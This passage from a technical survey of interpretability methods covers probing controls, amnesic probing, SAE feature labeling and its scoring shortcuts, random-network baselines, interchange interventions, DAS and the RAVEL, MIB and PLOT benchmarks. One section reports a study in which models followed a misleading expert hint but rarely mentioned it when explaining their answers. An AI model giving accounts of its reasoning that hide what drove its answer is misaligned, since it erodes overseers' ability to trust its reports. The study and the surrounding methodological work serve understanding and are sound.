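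Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but it doesn't show that the model uses the property. A probe on coordinate 1 of the toy encoder predicts number perfectly, but can match only 75% of random two-way tags on average because it can't tell "dogs" from "pumps". Its selectivity is therefore 25 points, even though coordinate 1 has no effect on the choice of verb.

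### Removing the property

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing that property and checking whether the model gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed six properties from BERT's final vectors, using the repeated erasure that Lasri and colleagues later applied to grammatical number. Any removal might do some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

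| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

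A probe can predict fairly well whether a word starts a phrase, but removing that information doesn't hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using it in an earlier layer. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to establish that accuracy and damage are unrelated in general, but the phrase-start result shows that a good probe score doesn't guarantee use.

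The word-prediction scores are high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the team hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random directions. So BERT may make a little use of this information after all, on the task it was trained for.

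The large effects at the top of the table are also less reliable than they look. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the experiments and needed to remove 779 directions to erase grammatical relations. The control removed 779 random directions, which wipes out almost the whole vector because a BERT vector has only 768 numbers. Word prediction accuracy fell to 4.7% in the control and to 8.7% after the targeted removal. The control also did more damage than the targeted removal for a finer set of part-of-speech tags, so the comparison gave no evidence that BERT uses either property.

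More precise methods do give such evidence. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of words with that label. It needed only 41 directions for grammatical relations. Removing them lowered probe accuracy to 14.3%, barely above the 11.4% from always guessing the most common label. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered word prediction accuracy to 86.8%.

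BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but the effect is about 7 to 15 percentage points, not the original 87. Most of the original drop probably came from damage to other information. Another test supports this. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct labels back and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered to 96.8% after mean projection but only to 87.1% after the original method.

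### Predicting the vector from known properties

Probe accuracies for different properties are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. For example, probes on the speech encoder wav2vec2 identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't mean that the speaker matters more to the representation.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of prediction. Its encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the vector from a list of known properties, scored by the unexplained variance, UV = 1 − FVE. To measure syntax's contribution, they remove the syntactic properties from the list, refit the regression, and record how much UV rises. This puts all properties on one scale. It also separates correlated properties, because the rise in UV reflects only what the remaining properties can't predict.

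In wav2vec2, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity, even though probes read the speaker more accurately. In a version of the model tuned to recognize speakers, probes could still read speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variance there. For BERT, removing either word meanings or syntax from the list raised UV, though removing word meanings raised it more. So the success of syntax probes isn't entirely due to word identity.

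All of this is correlational, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. The encoding probe describes how vectors differ between texts, without changing a vector or running the reader. In the toy encoder, number accounts for two-thirds of the variance, and it would still do so if the reader ignored both number coordinates. If a property is missing from the list, the probe may attribute its contribution to a correlated property that is on the list. The size of a contribution also depends partly on how richly the researchers describe each property, which makes rankings uncertain.

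### How models name and grade features

Probes start from a property that somebody has chosen, but an SAE produces thousands or millions of unnamed features. That is far too many for people to label, so researchers use language models. One model is given the passages on which a feature was most active and writes a label, such as "words related to economic development". Another model then uses the label to make predictions about other passages.

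There are three common tests. In simulation, the model guesses the feature's activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between these guesses and the real activations. In detection, the model reads a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the label. Detection and fuzzing scores are usually AUROC or balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active passages and on inactive ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

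A perfect score would show that the label correctly describes which texts activate the feature. The three tests don't involve the layers after the feature, so they can't show what the feature does. The surplus plural features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia could have accurate labels and still have no effect on the verb.

### Passing the test without the label

A label score may not depend much on the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well simple rules could do on these tests without using the label or the text. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The runs covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model.

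The software behind these runs marks tokens differently in active and inactive passages. In active passages, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the highest activation. In inactive passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on the average number of tokens with any activation in active passages. Inactive passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9. A rule that answers "no" whenever a passage has exactly that fixed number of marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

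This rule needs the fixed number as an input. A version that infers the number from the marks in a run scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of runs for a newer model, Gemma 2, it was unclear whether that version scored higher than the language models.

Simulation data have a similar weakness. The strongest activation was on the middle token in 91.3% of the active GPT-2 passages, because the software had cut the passages around that activation. Always predicting activation on only the middle token gave an average correlation of 0.732.

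A shortcut existed, but the language models didn't necessarily use it. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing test so that active and inactive passages had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have relied on the position of the marks, since it accepted active passages 24 points less often when the middle token had no mark.

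Chen also did not find that shortcuts changed the ranking of features, but this is weak reassurance because the test for a changed ranking failed to detect a shortcut that Chen had planted on purpose. The results mainly show that a high score can be misleading. For example, a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weaker evidence for a label than it seems, because counting marks gives 0.97.

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence for a label e only if

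score(e) > S and score(e′) ≤ S

where S is the best score of any rule that ignores the label and the text, and e′ is a shuffled label. Some scorers do come out well under such controls. On passages cut at random points, where always picking the middle token scores almost nothing, a commercial model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 and 0.019. So the labels do carry real information about when features are active.

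### Scores from networks that have learned nothing

Even a score that doesn't depend on shortcuts needs a baseline, which is the score the same method gets when there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for this baseline by training SAEs on language models with random weights. A method that reveals learned computation should score much lower on a network that has learned nothing than on a trained one.

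They used models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but keeping the trained tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions
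- a control in which every token gets a new random vector each time it occurs

The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, with 32 active at once, and were trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 random features from each SAE and was also used to do the fuzzing test on those labels.

The networks with random weights generally scored much closer to the trained models than to the control on both reconstruction and labels. This held across model sizes and layers, and repeating the test on two of the models with a billion training tokens gave similar results. Loss recovered was the main reconstruction measure that didn't allow a fair comparison, because an untrained model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

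The label test was also insensitive to SAE quality. In Pythia-1B, much smaller SAEs with only four active features were clearly worse at reconstructing activations, but their labels scored about the same.

A random network can have features that are easy to label, and the labels can be accurate about the text even though the network has learned nothing. Except in the control, every word gets the same starting vector each time it appears, and random layers preserve much of that information, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to one word. In a random version of Pythia-6.9B, one feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another feature responded to "tasks", and its label described nouns for tasks, responsibilities and jobs.

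The average scores hid differences between the trained and random models. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models, but stayed tied to one or a few tokens in the random ones. In random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that responded to more varied tokens tended to have worse labels, but the trained version also had features that responded to many different tokens and had good labels. The scores varied more from layer to layer in the smaller models, and in the trained 6.9B model the label scores dropped in later layers.

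Heap and colleagues show that the average label score can be high without any learned computation behind it. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Labels for the control scored much lower, so the test can at least detect when activations have no stable relation to the words.

Another kind of baseline keeps the trained network and randomizes part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. One version kept the dictionary directions at their random starting values, and another did the same for the weights that determine when each feature is active. A third let the directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to the random start at 0.8 or higher.

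| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The network behind these SAEs is trained, and so is part of each SAE, so they are not a fully random baseline. Even in the third version, a direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a component of length 0.6, perpendicular to that start, that training was free to set. The small differences show that learning the whole dictionary barely improves standard scores, but they don't show that the partly random features are meaningless.

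### Testing an explanation against stated alternatives

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares plausible explanations of random networks to the apparent brain activity that an fMRI study found in a dead salmon. It argues that interpretability needs a similar statistical remedy, in which researchers treat an explanation as an estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives.

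For a probe, the test works as follows. Researchers train the probe on the real network and call its accuracy T. They then make B random versions of the network, train a new probe on each, and count how many reach at least T. If k of them do, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained network's probe accuracy, p = 8/101, or about 0.08. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the probe's accuracy would not count as evidence that the trained network learned anything. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

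Comparing probes on trained and random networks changes the results of some familiar experiments. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. BERT may still encode sentiment, but the words of a review already reveal a lot about it, and a random network passes much of that on, so these probes can't show what training added. The experiment also used only 1,000 reviews, and the later layers had a growing advantage over the random networks, though not a significant one.

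What a probe test can show depends on the baseline. One experiment with Pythia-160m kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. Probes on the word vectors of place names alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' latitude and longitude. Passing the vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers were clearly better than the random ones, so they add some information about location. A comparison with guessing would have also attributed to them the 45% that the word vectors already explained.

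Even a very small p-value for probe accuracy or a label score does not show that the encoder uses the information it contains. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim, which more data cannot fix.

Its more general proposal is to define an explanation by the questions it has to answer. Write q for a question about the network, such as "What will the output be if this coordinate is −1?", and D for the error in an explanation's answer. The explanation's overall error is then

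L(e) = the average of D(the network's answer to q, the answer e gives to q)

Probe accuracy is the special case in which all the questions are about predictions on ordinary text. Interchange intervention accuracy equals 1 − L when all the questions are about swaps and each answer is scored as either right or wrong. Researchers can still choose questions that favor their explanation, but they have to say which ones they chose.

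If several explanations answer all the questions equally well, the evidence doesn't favor one, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting them all. In the toy encoder, "the verb depends on coordinate 1" and "the verb depends on coordinate 2" do equally well until the questions include a swap.

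## Testing an explanation by changing the representation

Swapping one coordinate between two sentences showed that the toy encoder's reader takes the verb's number from coordinate 2, not from coordinate 1. In a real model, a single swap proves little because an output can change for many reasons. Researchers therefore repeat the swap, called an interchange intervention or activation patching, on many pairs of texts and count how often the explanation predicts the result.

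### One swap, step by step

The explanation has to be precise enough to predict an output. The test then has five steps:

1. Choose two texts, a base and a source.
2. Work out the predicted output, which is the output for the base text if the named property had the value it has in the source text.
3. Run the encoder on both texts, and replace the named part of the base's vector with the same part of the source's vector.
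4. Run the reader on the mixed vector.
5. Check whether the output is the predicted one.

With h_b and h_s for the two vectors, step 3 is

h′ = h_b + WWᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The columns of W are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the named part. Multiplying by WWᵀ keeps only the component of the difference that lies in this part, so the rest of the base's vector stays as it was. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is then

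IIA = (pairs for which R(h′) is the predicted output) / (all pairs)

The toy encoder's four sentences make 12 ordered pairs of different sentences. The explanation "the verb takes its number from coordinate 2" predicts that swapping coordinate 2 will give the verb the source's number. This happens for every pair, so the IIA is 12/12. If the explanation names coordinate 1 instead, swapping that coordinate always leaves the verb with the base's number. This matches the prediction only for the four pairs whose sentences agree in number, such as "The dogs" and "The pumps", so a completely wrong explanation still has an IIA of 4/12, or 33%.

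Researchers could also write an invented value into the vector, but most invented values never occur for any input (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *RAVEL*). A value taken from a source text does occur in that part of the vector, although possibly never together with the rest of the base text's vector.

### Swaps in language models

A pair of texts is most informative when the predicted output differs from the normal answers to both texts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses such pairs to test whether a language model carries the one when it adds. The base is "17+25=", which has a carry, and the source is "30+47=", which doesn't. If a subspace holds only the carry, swapping in its value from the source should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. If the subspace holds the whole answer, the same swap would produce 77.

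Multiple-choice questions can separate two explanations in the same way. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example in which the base question is about the color of coconuts. Its options are labeled X, C, P and A, and the right answer is the second, C. The source question's options are labeled K, B, Q and D, and the right answer is the fourth, D. If the swapped part holds the answer's position, the model should now output "A", the fourth label in the base question. If it holds the answer's letter, the model should output "D".

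Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made a looser edit of the same kind. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their explanation was that the model first works out the state and then looks up its capital. When they replaced the model's representation of "Texas" with that of "California", its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had simply memorized a link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should not have changed the answer. The experiment supports the two-step explanation for this prompt, but it doesn't show how often the explanation would hold for others.

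### Learning which part to swap

So far, we have assumed that the explanation specifies which part of the representation to change. Researchers often have a hypothesis about the computation, such as carrying the one in addition, but don't know which directions in the representation encode the variable.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns those directions. The researcher picks a layer, a token and a number of directions k, and DAS starts with k random perpendicular directions. For each training pair it swaps the component along these directions, runs the rest of the model and computes the loss

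−log p(predicted output | h′)

It then adjusts the directions to lower this loss, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The researcher usually repeats the search for several layers and values of k, then tests the best result on new pairs.

A probe learns from labels for the text, while DAS learns from the reader's output after a swap. On the toy encoder, nothing in the probe's training favors coordinate 2 over coordinate 1. DAS would learn to avoid coordinate 1, because swapping it never changes the verb. But it might not find coordinate 2 alone, because swapping a slanted direction that includes enough of coordinate 2 also flips the verb.

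*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) was an early comparison of the two approaches. It adapted a collection of grammar tests for interventions and measured how strongly swaps along different directions changed the word predictions of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. DAS had larger effects than linear probes and the other methods, as expected, since it trains on the effect itself. Still, the comparison shows that the direction from which a property is easiest to read is often not the best one for changing it.

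Masking is a more restricted alternative to DAS. It keeps the existing coordinates, or the features of an SAE, and learns only which of them to swap.

### Editing a feature without adding damage

Swapping SAE features involves an extra difficulty, because the SAE doesn't rebuild the vector exactly. With z for the feature values, D for the dictionary and b for an offset, the original vector is

h = b + Dz + e

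where e is the reconstruction error. Changing z to z′ and giving the reader b + Dz′ makes two changes at once, the intended edit and the loss of e.

For example, take the version of the toy encoder with vectors (n, n, 0.1t), and an SAE that rebuilds only (n, n, 0). If someone switches the number feature from plural to singular and inserts the rebuilt vector (−1, −1, 0), the verb changes and the topic disappears. The number feature would seem to control both.

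The remedy is to add the error back:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

A null edit (z′ = z) now leaves h unchanged, so any change in the output comes from the edit. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend this form together with other checks. They warn that the edited vector may still be unlike any the model normally produces, which is one reason to take replacement values from real texts.

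### Changing one property and leaving the others alone

Swapping the toy encoder's whole vector also gives the predicted verb in all 12 pairs. But the swap replaces the topic too, and the topic label stays the same in only four pairs. An explanation of where in the vector grammatical number is encoded therefore has to pass a second test.

RAVEL has a test for each requirement. The cause test checks whether swapping the part named in the explanation changes the named property, and the isolation test checks whether the swap leaves other properties unchanged. Suppose the explanation says that a certain subspace holds a city's continent, and the source text is "Tokyo is a large city".

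| Test | Base text | Normal output | Output if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Asia |
| Isolation | People in Paris speak | French | French |

The cause score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source city's continent. The isolation score is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base city's answer to a question about another attribute, averaged over the other attributes.

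The dataset has 3,552 cities with six attributes each, and smaller sets of Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, generally on prompts that it answers correctly. They swapped parts of the vector at the last token of the entity's name and used the best layer for each method. One test used entities that were not in the method's training data, and the other used new prompts.

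| Method | What it learns from | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | nothing | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | the vectors, plus a probe to choose features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Probe trained to erase the attribute | attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Masking | outputs after swaps | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | outputs after swaps | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained on both tests | outputs after swaps | 60.1% | 65.6% |

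These scores average cause and isolation. Methods that learn from swaps mostly did best, and adding isolation to the training loss helped further. The SAE may be at some disadvantage because its features were decoded without the reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues note that leaving out this error makes the method less faithful to the model.

Ordinary DAS trains only for the cause test, so the subspace it finds for one attribute can also affect others. When it found a subspace for a city's continent, swapping that subspace also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score, since swapping more of the vector carries over more information about the source city.

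A low isolation score can be due to the model rather than the method. All five methods that learned from labels or swaps had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude, but language and continent could be separated. The model may store some attributes together, or compute one from another. If it computes a city's language from its country, then changing the country should change the language, and the isolation test will give a low score to an explanation that is right about the country.

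The results also depend on the layer. With DAS trained on both tests, the cause score for a city's country was already fairly high at layer 8, but the isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An explanation of how Llama stores the country could therefore be quite accurate for layer 16 but poor for layer 8.

### Pairs where nothing should change

The toy encoder's false explanation scored 33% because some pairs had the same number. A test set with more such pairs would be even more generous. Suppose 70 of 100 pairs should give the same output after the swap as before. A method that finds nothing, and so changes nothing, is right on all 70. Another method finds roughly the right part, but its edits are messy:

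| Method | Right when the output should change | Right when it should not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds nothing | 0 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 70% |
| Finds roughly the right part | 27 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 69% |

The useless method ranks first by overall score. The difference is obvious when the two columns are reported separately, as 0% and 100% against 90% and 60%.

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) makes this argument against earlier work that mixed the two kinds of pair. It uses a sensitivity set, in which the source has a different value of the named variable, and an invariance set, in which the source has the same value. The invariance set differs from RAVEL's isolation test, in which the source usually has a different value but the question is about another property.

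The PLOT paper reports sensitivity and invariance separately for a small network that compares two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. PLOT finds the neurons to swap by matching the effects of neural swaps to the effects the explanation predicts, without the gradient training that DAS needs. For the variable "the first pair is equal", PLOT scored 99.2% on sensitivity and 99.9% on invariance, while DAS scored 99.4% and nearly 100%.

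Chang and colleagues don't always separate the two sets. For a network that adds binary numbers, they average the scores on the two sets with equal weight, so a method that changes nothing would score 50%. For multiple-choice questions, they test only pairs where the variable changes. A method then gets no credit for changing nothing, but the test can't detect whether it also changes the answer when it shouldn't.

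### Random and scrambled edits

A more general safeguard is to measure how well an uninformative edit does. The simplest control swaps a random subspace with the same number of directions as the one being tested, at the same place in the model. Muratore and Mathis ran this control on the tasks from MIB, which include a version of RAVEL with three attributes of cities. In half of that version's pairs, the question is about the swapped attribute. The figures are for Gemma-2 2B at the best layer.

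| Swapped attribute | Random subspace | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 62% | 85% |
| Country | 51% | 67% |
| Language | 55% | 70% |

The 67% score for country is only about a third of the way from the random subspace's score to a perfect score. The random subspace scores higher for continent, presumably because the two cities are often on the same continent.

A baseline can even score 100%. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should say "Mary", the name that appears only once. One explanation for GPT-2 small uses two variables, the position of the repeated name and its identity. For the identity variable, making no edit gives an IIA of 100%, a random subspace gives 99.4% and DAS gives 98.8%. Replacing that variable never changes which name the model should choose, so accuracy can't distinguish the methods. MIB therefore scores the task by how far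 the model's preference between the names moves. Accuracy does separate the methods for the position variable, where making no edit gives 33.3%, a random subspace 40.5% and DAS 79.0%.

A random subspace is sometimes too weak a baseline. Eftekharizadeh (2026) shows this in *What Would Falsify It?*, using multiple-choice questions that each came with a misleading hint, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the hint when explaining their answers, and Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation used it anyway.

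In the most promising case, most of the effect of editing the model along a learned direction had nothing to do with the identity of the hint. The direction predicted which option the hint had named with an R² of 0.95, and editing along it had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then ran the same fitting procedure on scrambled labels, so that the resulting direction could carry no information about which hint went with which question. Edits of about the same size along this direction still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

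The recommended measure is the difference

specificity = effect of the tested edit − effect of the matched edit

where the matched edit comes from the same procedure without the property's identity. The sizes of the edits also have to match. Giving two directions the same length doesn't ensure this, because real activations may differ more along one than along the other. A fourth model did pass one of these tests, but the tested and matched edits had different sizes, which leaves the result ambiguous.

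The failed control means that the original effect wasn't good evidence that the models used the hint when generating their explanations, even though it would have looked convincing compared with the effect of a random direction. The models could still have used the hint through another layer or in a form that this direction misses.

### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Results for different methods are hard to compare when each paper uses its own models, pairs and scores. MIB provides a standard set of each for four tasks: choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colors, and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

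The benchmark has two tracks. One covers circuits, sets of model components and connections that are supposed to produce a behavior. The other covers variables inside a vector, such as the carry, and uses the swaps described above.

To test a circuit C, Mueller and colleagues keep its connections as they are and replace everything outside it with values from another input. If the circuit is right, the answer should hardly change. With m for how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the other input's answer, N for the full model and ∅ for a model with everything replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

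f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A value of 1 means the circuit's output favors the right answer as strongly as the full model's does. Larger circuits reach this value more easily, so MIB measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then computes two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better.

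CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose we test only three sizes, and f is 0 with no connections, 0.8 with half of them and 1 with all of them. Joining the points with straight lines gives a CPR of 0.65 and a CMD of 0.35. Another method leaves out connections that work against the right answer, so its f at half size is 2. Its CPR is better, at 1.25, but its CMD is worse, at 0.50, because the connections it keeps favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. CMD is the more relevant score for explaining what the model does.

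The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect instead of swapping connections one at a time. On the name task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 for all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On the harder half of the science questions, its CMD was 0.22 for Llama.

Surprisingly, swapping each connection individually and measuring the exact effect wasn't always better than the estimate. It gave a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen. Because this method is slow, Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it. They also point out that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many connections together.

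### SAE features and plain neurons

In the track for variables, Mueller and colleagues found that DAS performed best overall and that SAE features were no better than neurons (the ordinary coordinates of the vector). They learned a mask to choose features from public SAEs for each variable, and did the same for neurons, so both selections were fitted to the task in the same way. The table gives IIA for Gemma-2 2B at the best layer, and includes the random subspace that Muratore and Mathis added.

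| Variable | Random subspace | Whole vector | Neurons | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer (colors) | 33% | 77% | 84% | 65% | 93% |
| Letter of the answer (colors) | 28% | 100% | 99% | 90% | 97% |
| Position of the answer (science) | 33% | 74% | 80% | 70% | 88% |
| Carry in addition | 26% | 35% | 43% | 44% | 35% |

The perfect score for the whole vector on the answer's letter is easy to get, because once a model has computed its answer, copying its entire final vector to another question copies the answer too. Scoring well on the position is harder, because the model still has to look up the letter at that position in the base question.

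The carry is the exception to DAS's lead. No method gets half of the pairs right in Gemma, and the best in Llama, DAS, gets 65%. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or the model may not add by carrying the one. Swaps test the location and the proposed algorithm together, so we can't tell from a failure which was wrong.

The comparison between neurons and SAE features also depends somewhat on the scoring. MIB accepts any output that contains the expected letter after a space. Chang and colleagues considered this too lenient and required the model's top next token to be that letter. On their own multiple-choice questions, neurons were still better for the position (79% against 71%), but SAE features were better for the letter (80% against 66%). Masking the principal components of the vectors, the directions of greatest variance, beat both on average. So SAE features can be better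 for a particular variable, but there is no sign that they are generally better for this purpose.

### Later results on these tasks

In a shared task in late 2025, four teams submitted ten methods for improving on the benchmark's results (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). For circuits, averaging several methods' scores raised Qwen's CPR on the name task from 1.63 to 1.88. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign from one sample to the next. This often brought the circuit slightly closer to the full model, but it did worse for Llama on the color questions, where the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method. For variables, one team made large gains with nonlinear maps.

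The 2026 work has mostly reduced the resources DAS needs. A full DAS search over all 26 layers of Gemma took Chang and colleagues about eight and a half hours for two variables and reached an average accuracy of 89.6%. Using PLOT to choose the layers first cut the time to 25 minutes, with an accuracy of 87.5%.

Muratore and Mathis's method, PSI, removes the need to write out an algorithm in advance. The researcher lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them. For the position of a multiple-choice answer, the list is the four labels, and the base should take the source's position. PSI then learns a subspace from the probabilities the unedited model gives those answers. With the same amount of training, PSI performed about as well as DAS, scoring 90.2% against DAS's 91.7% for the position variable in Gemma. It did worse than DAS on RAVEL, where the model's probabilities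 are often spread over many answers.

Training on the model's own answers also helps to explain its mistakes, which an explanation of a model should cover. DAS normally learns from correct answers instead. Muratore and Mathis tested both approaches on 111 pairs of science questions in which Gemma got the source question wrong. After the swap, Gemma's answer to the base question matched its wrong choice on the source question in 85.9% of pairs with PSI, but in only 72.1% with a subspace trained on the correct answers. MIB excludes pairs that the model answers incorrectly, so it leaves out the cases where the two explanations differ most. On its official score, the subspace trained on correct answers was slightly ahead, by 71.5% to 70.0%.

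They also tested how far an explanation carries over to a new format, using a subspace for the answer's position learned from questions with capital letters as labels. With lowercase letters, the subspace worked on every pair. When the source question used digits and the base used capitals, it still worked on 92% to 96% of pairs. But with digits in the base question, it worked on only 45% to 49%, even though Gemma answers such questions correctly 95% of the time. The subspace found by DAS showed the same pattern. So the subspace holds the position in a form that doesn't depend on the labels, but when the labels are digits, Gemma seems to get its answer partly from outside the subspace.

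## How an explanation can pass an intervention test and still be wrong

An interchange intervention shows how the reader responds to an altered vector, but an explanation is about the vectors the reader normally gets. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be high without supporting the explanation, either because the altered vectors go through a different computation from normal ones or because rival explanations predict the same outputs.

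### A swap that opens a new route

Suppose an encoder's vectors have two coordinates, (n, 0), where n is +1 for plural sentences and −1 for singular ones. The reader uses only coordinate 2, and outputs "is" if it is negative and "are" otherwise. Since coordinate 2 is always 0, the reader outputs "are" for every sentence, and whether a sentence is singular or plural has no effect on the verb.

Suppose someone claims that the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 carries the number to the verb, and tests this by swapping along v from a singular sentence, (−1, 0), into a plural one, (+1, 0). The two vectors differ by (−2, 0). The component of this difference along v is (−1, −1), so the swap gives

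(+1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

Coordinate 2 is now negative and the reader outputs "is", as the claim predicts. But coordinate 1 encoded grammatical number, not coordinate 2, and coordinate 1 has no effect on the reader, so swapping either coordinate alone leaves the verb as "are". The diagonal swap changes the verb because it takes the difference between the sentences in coordinate 1 and adds half of it to coordinate 2.

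Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, coordinate 1 is causally disconnected, because no change to it can affect the output. Coordinate 2 is dormant, because it could change the output but doesn't vary between real inputs. Let d and m be perpendicular directions of length 1, d disconnected and m dormant, and let W be the matrix by which the reader multiplies the vector. A swap along (d + m)/√2 then changes the result of that multiplication by

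½ [d · (h_s − h_b)] Wm

The bracketed term measures how much the two texts differ along the disconnected direction d, and Wm is the effect of the dormant direction m. Swapping along d alone has no effect because Wd is zero, and swapping along m alone has no effect because the texts don't differ along m.

The two-coordinate encoder has an obvious flaw: its reader writes the wrong verb for every singular sentence. Makelov and colleagues also give a version that works properly. A small network turns the input x into the vector (x, 0, x) and outputs twice coordinate 2 plus coordinate 3, which is x. Coordinate 2 is always 0 in normal operation, so only coordinate 3 carries x to the output. Yet swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from input 5 into input 1 turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Swapping coordinate 3 has the same effect on the output, so IIA is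 perfect for both directions.

### The illusion in GPT-2

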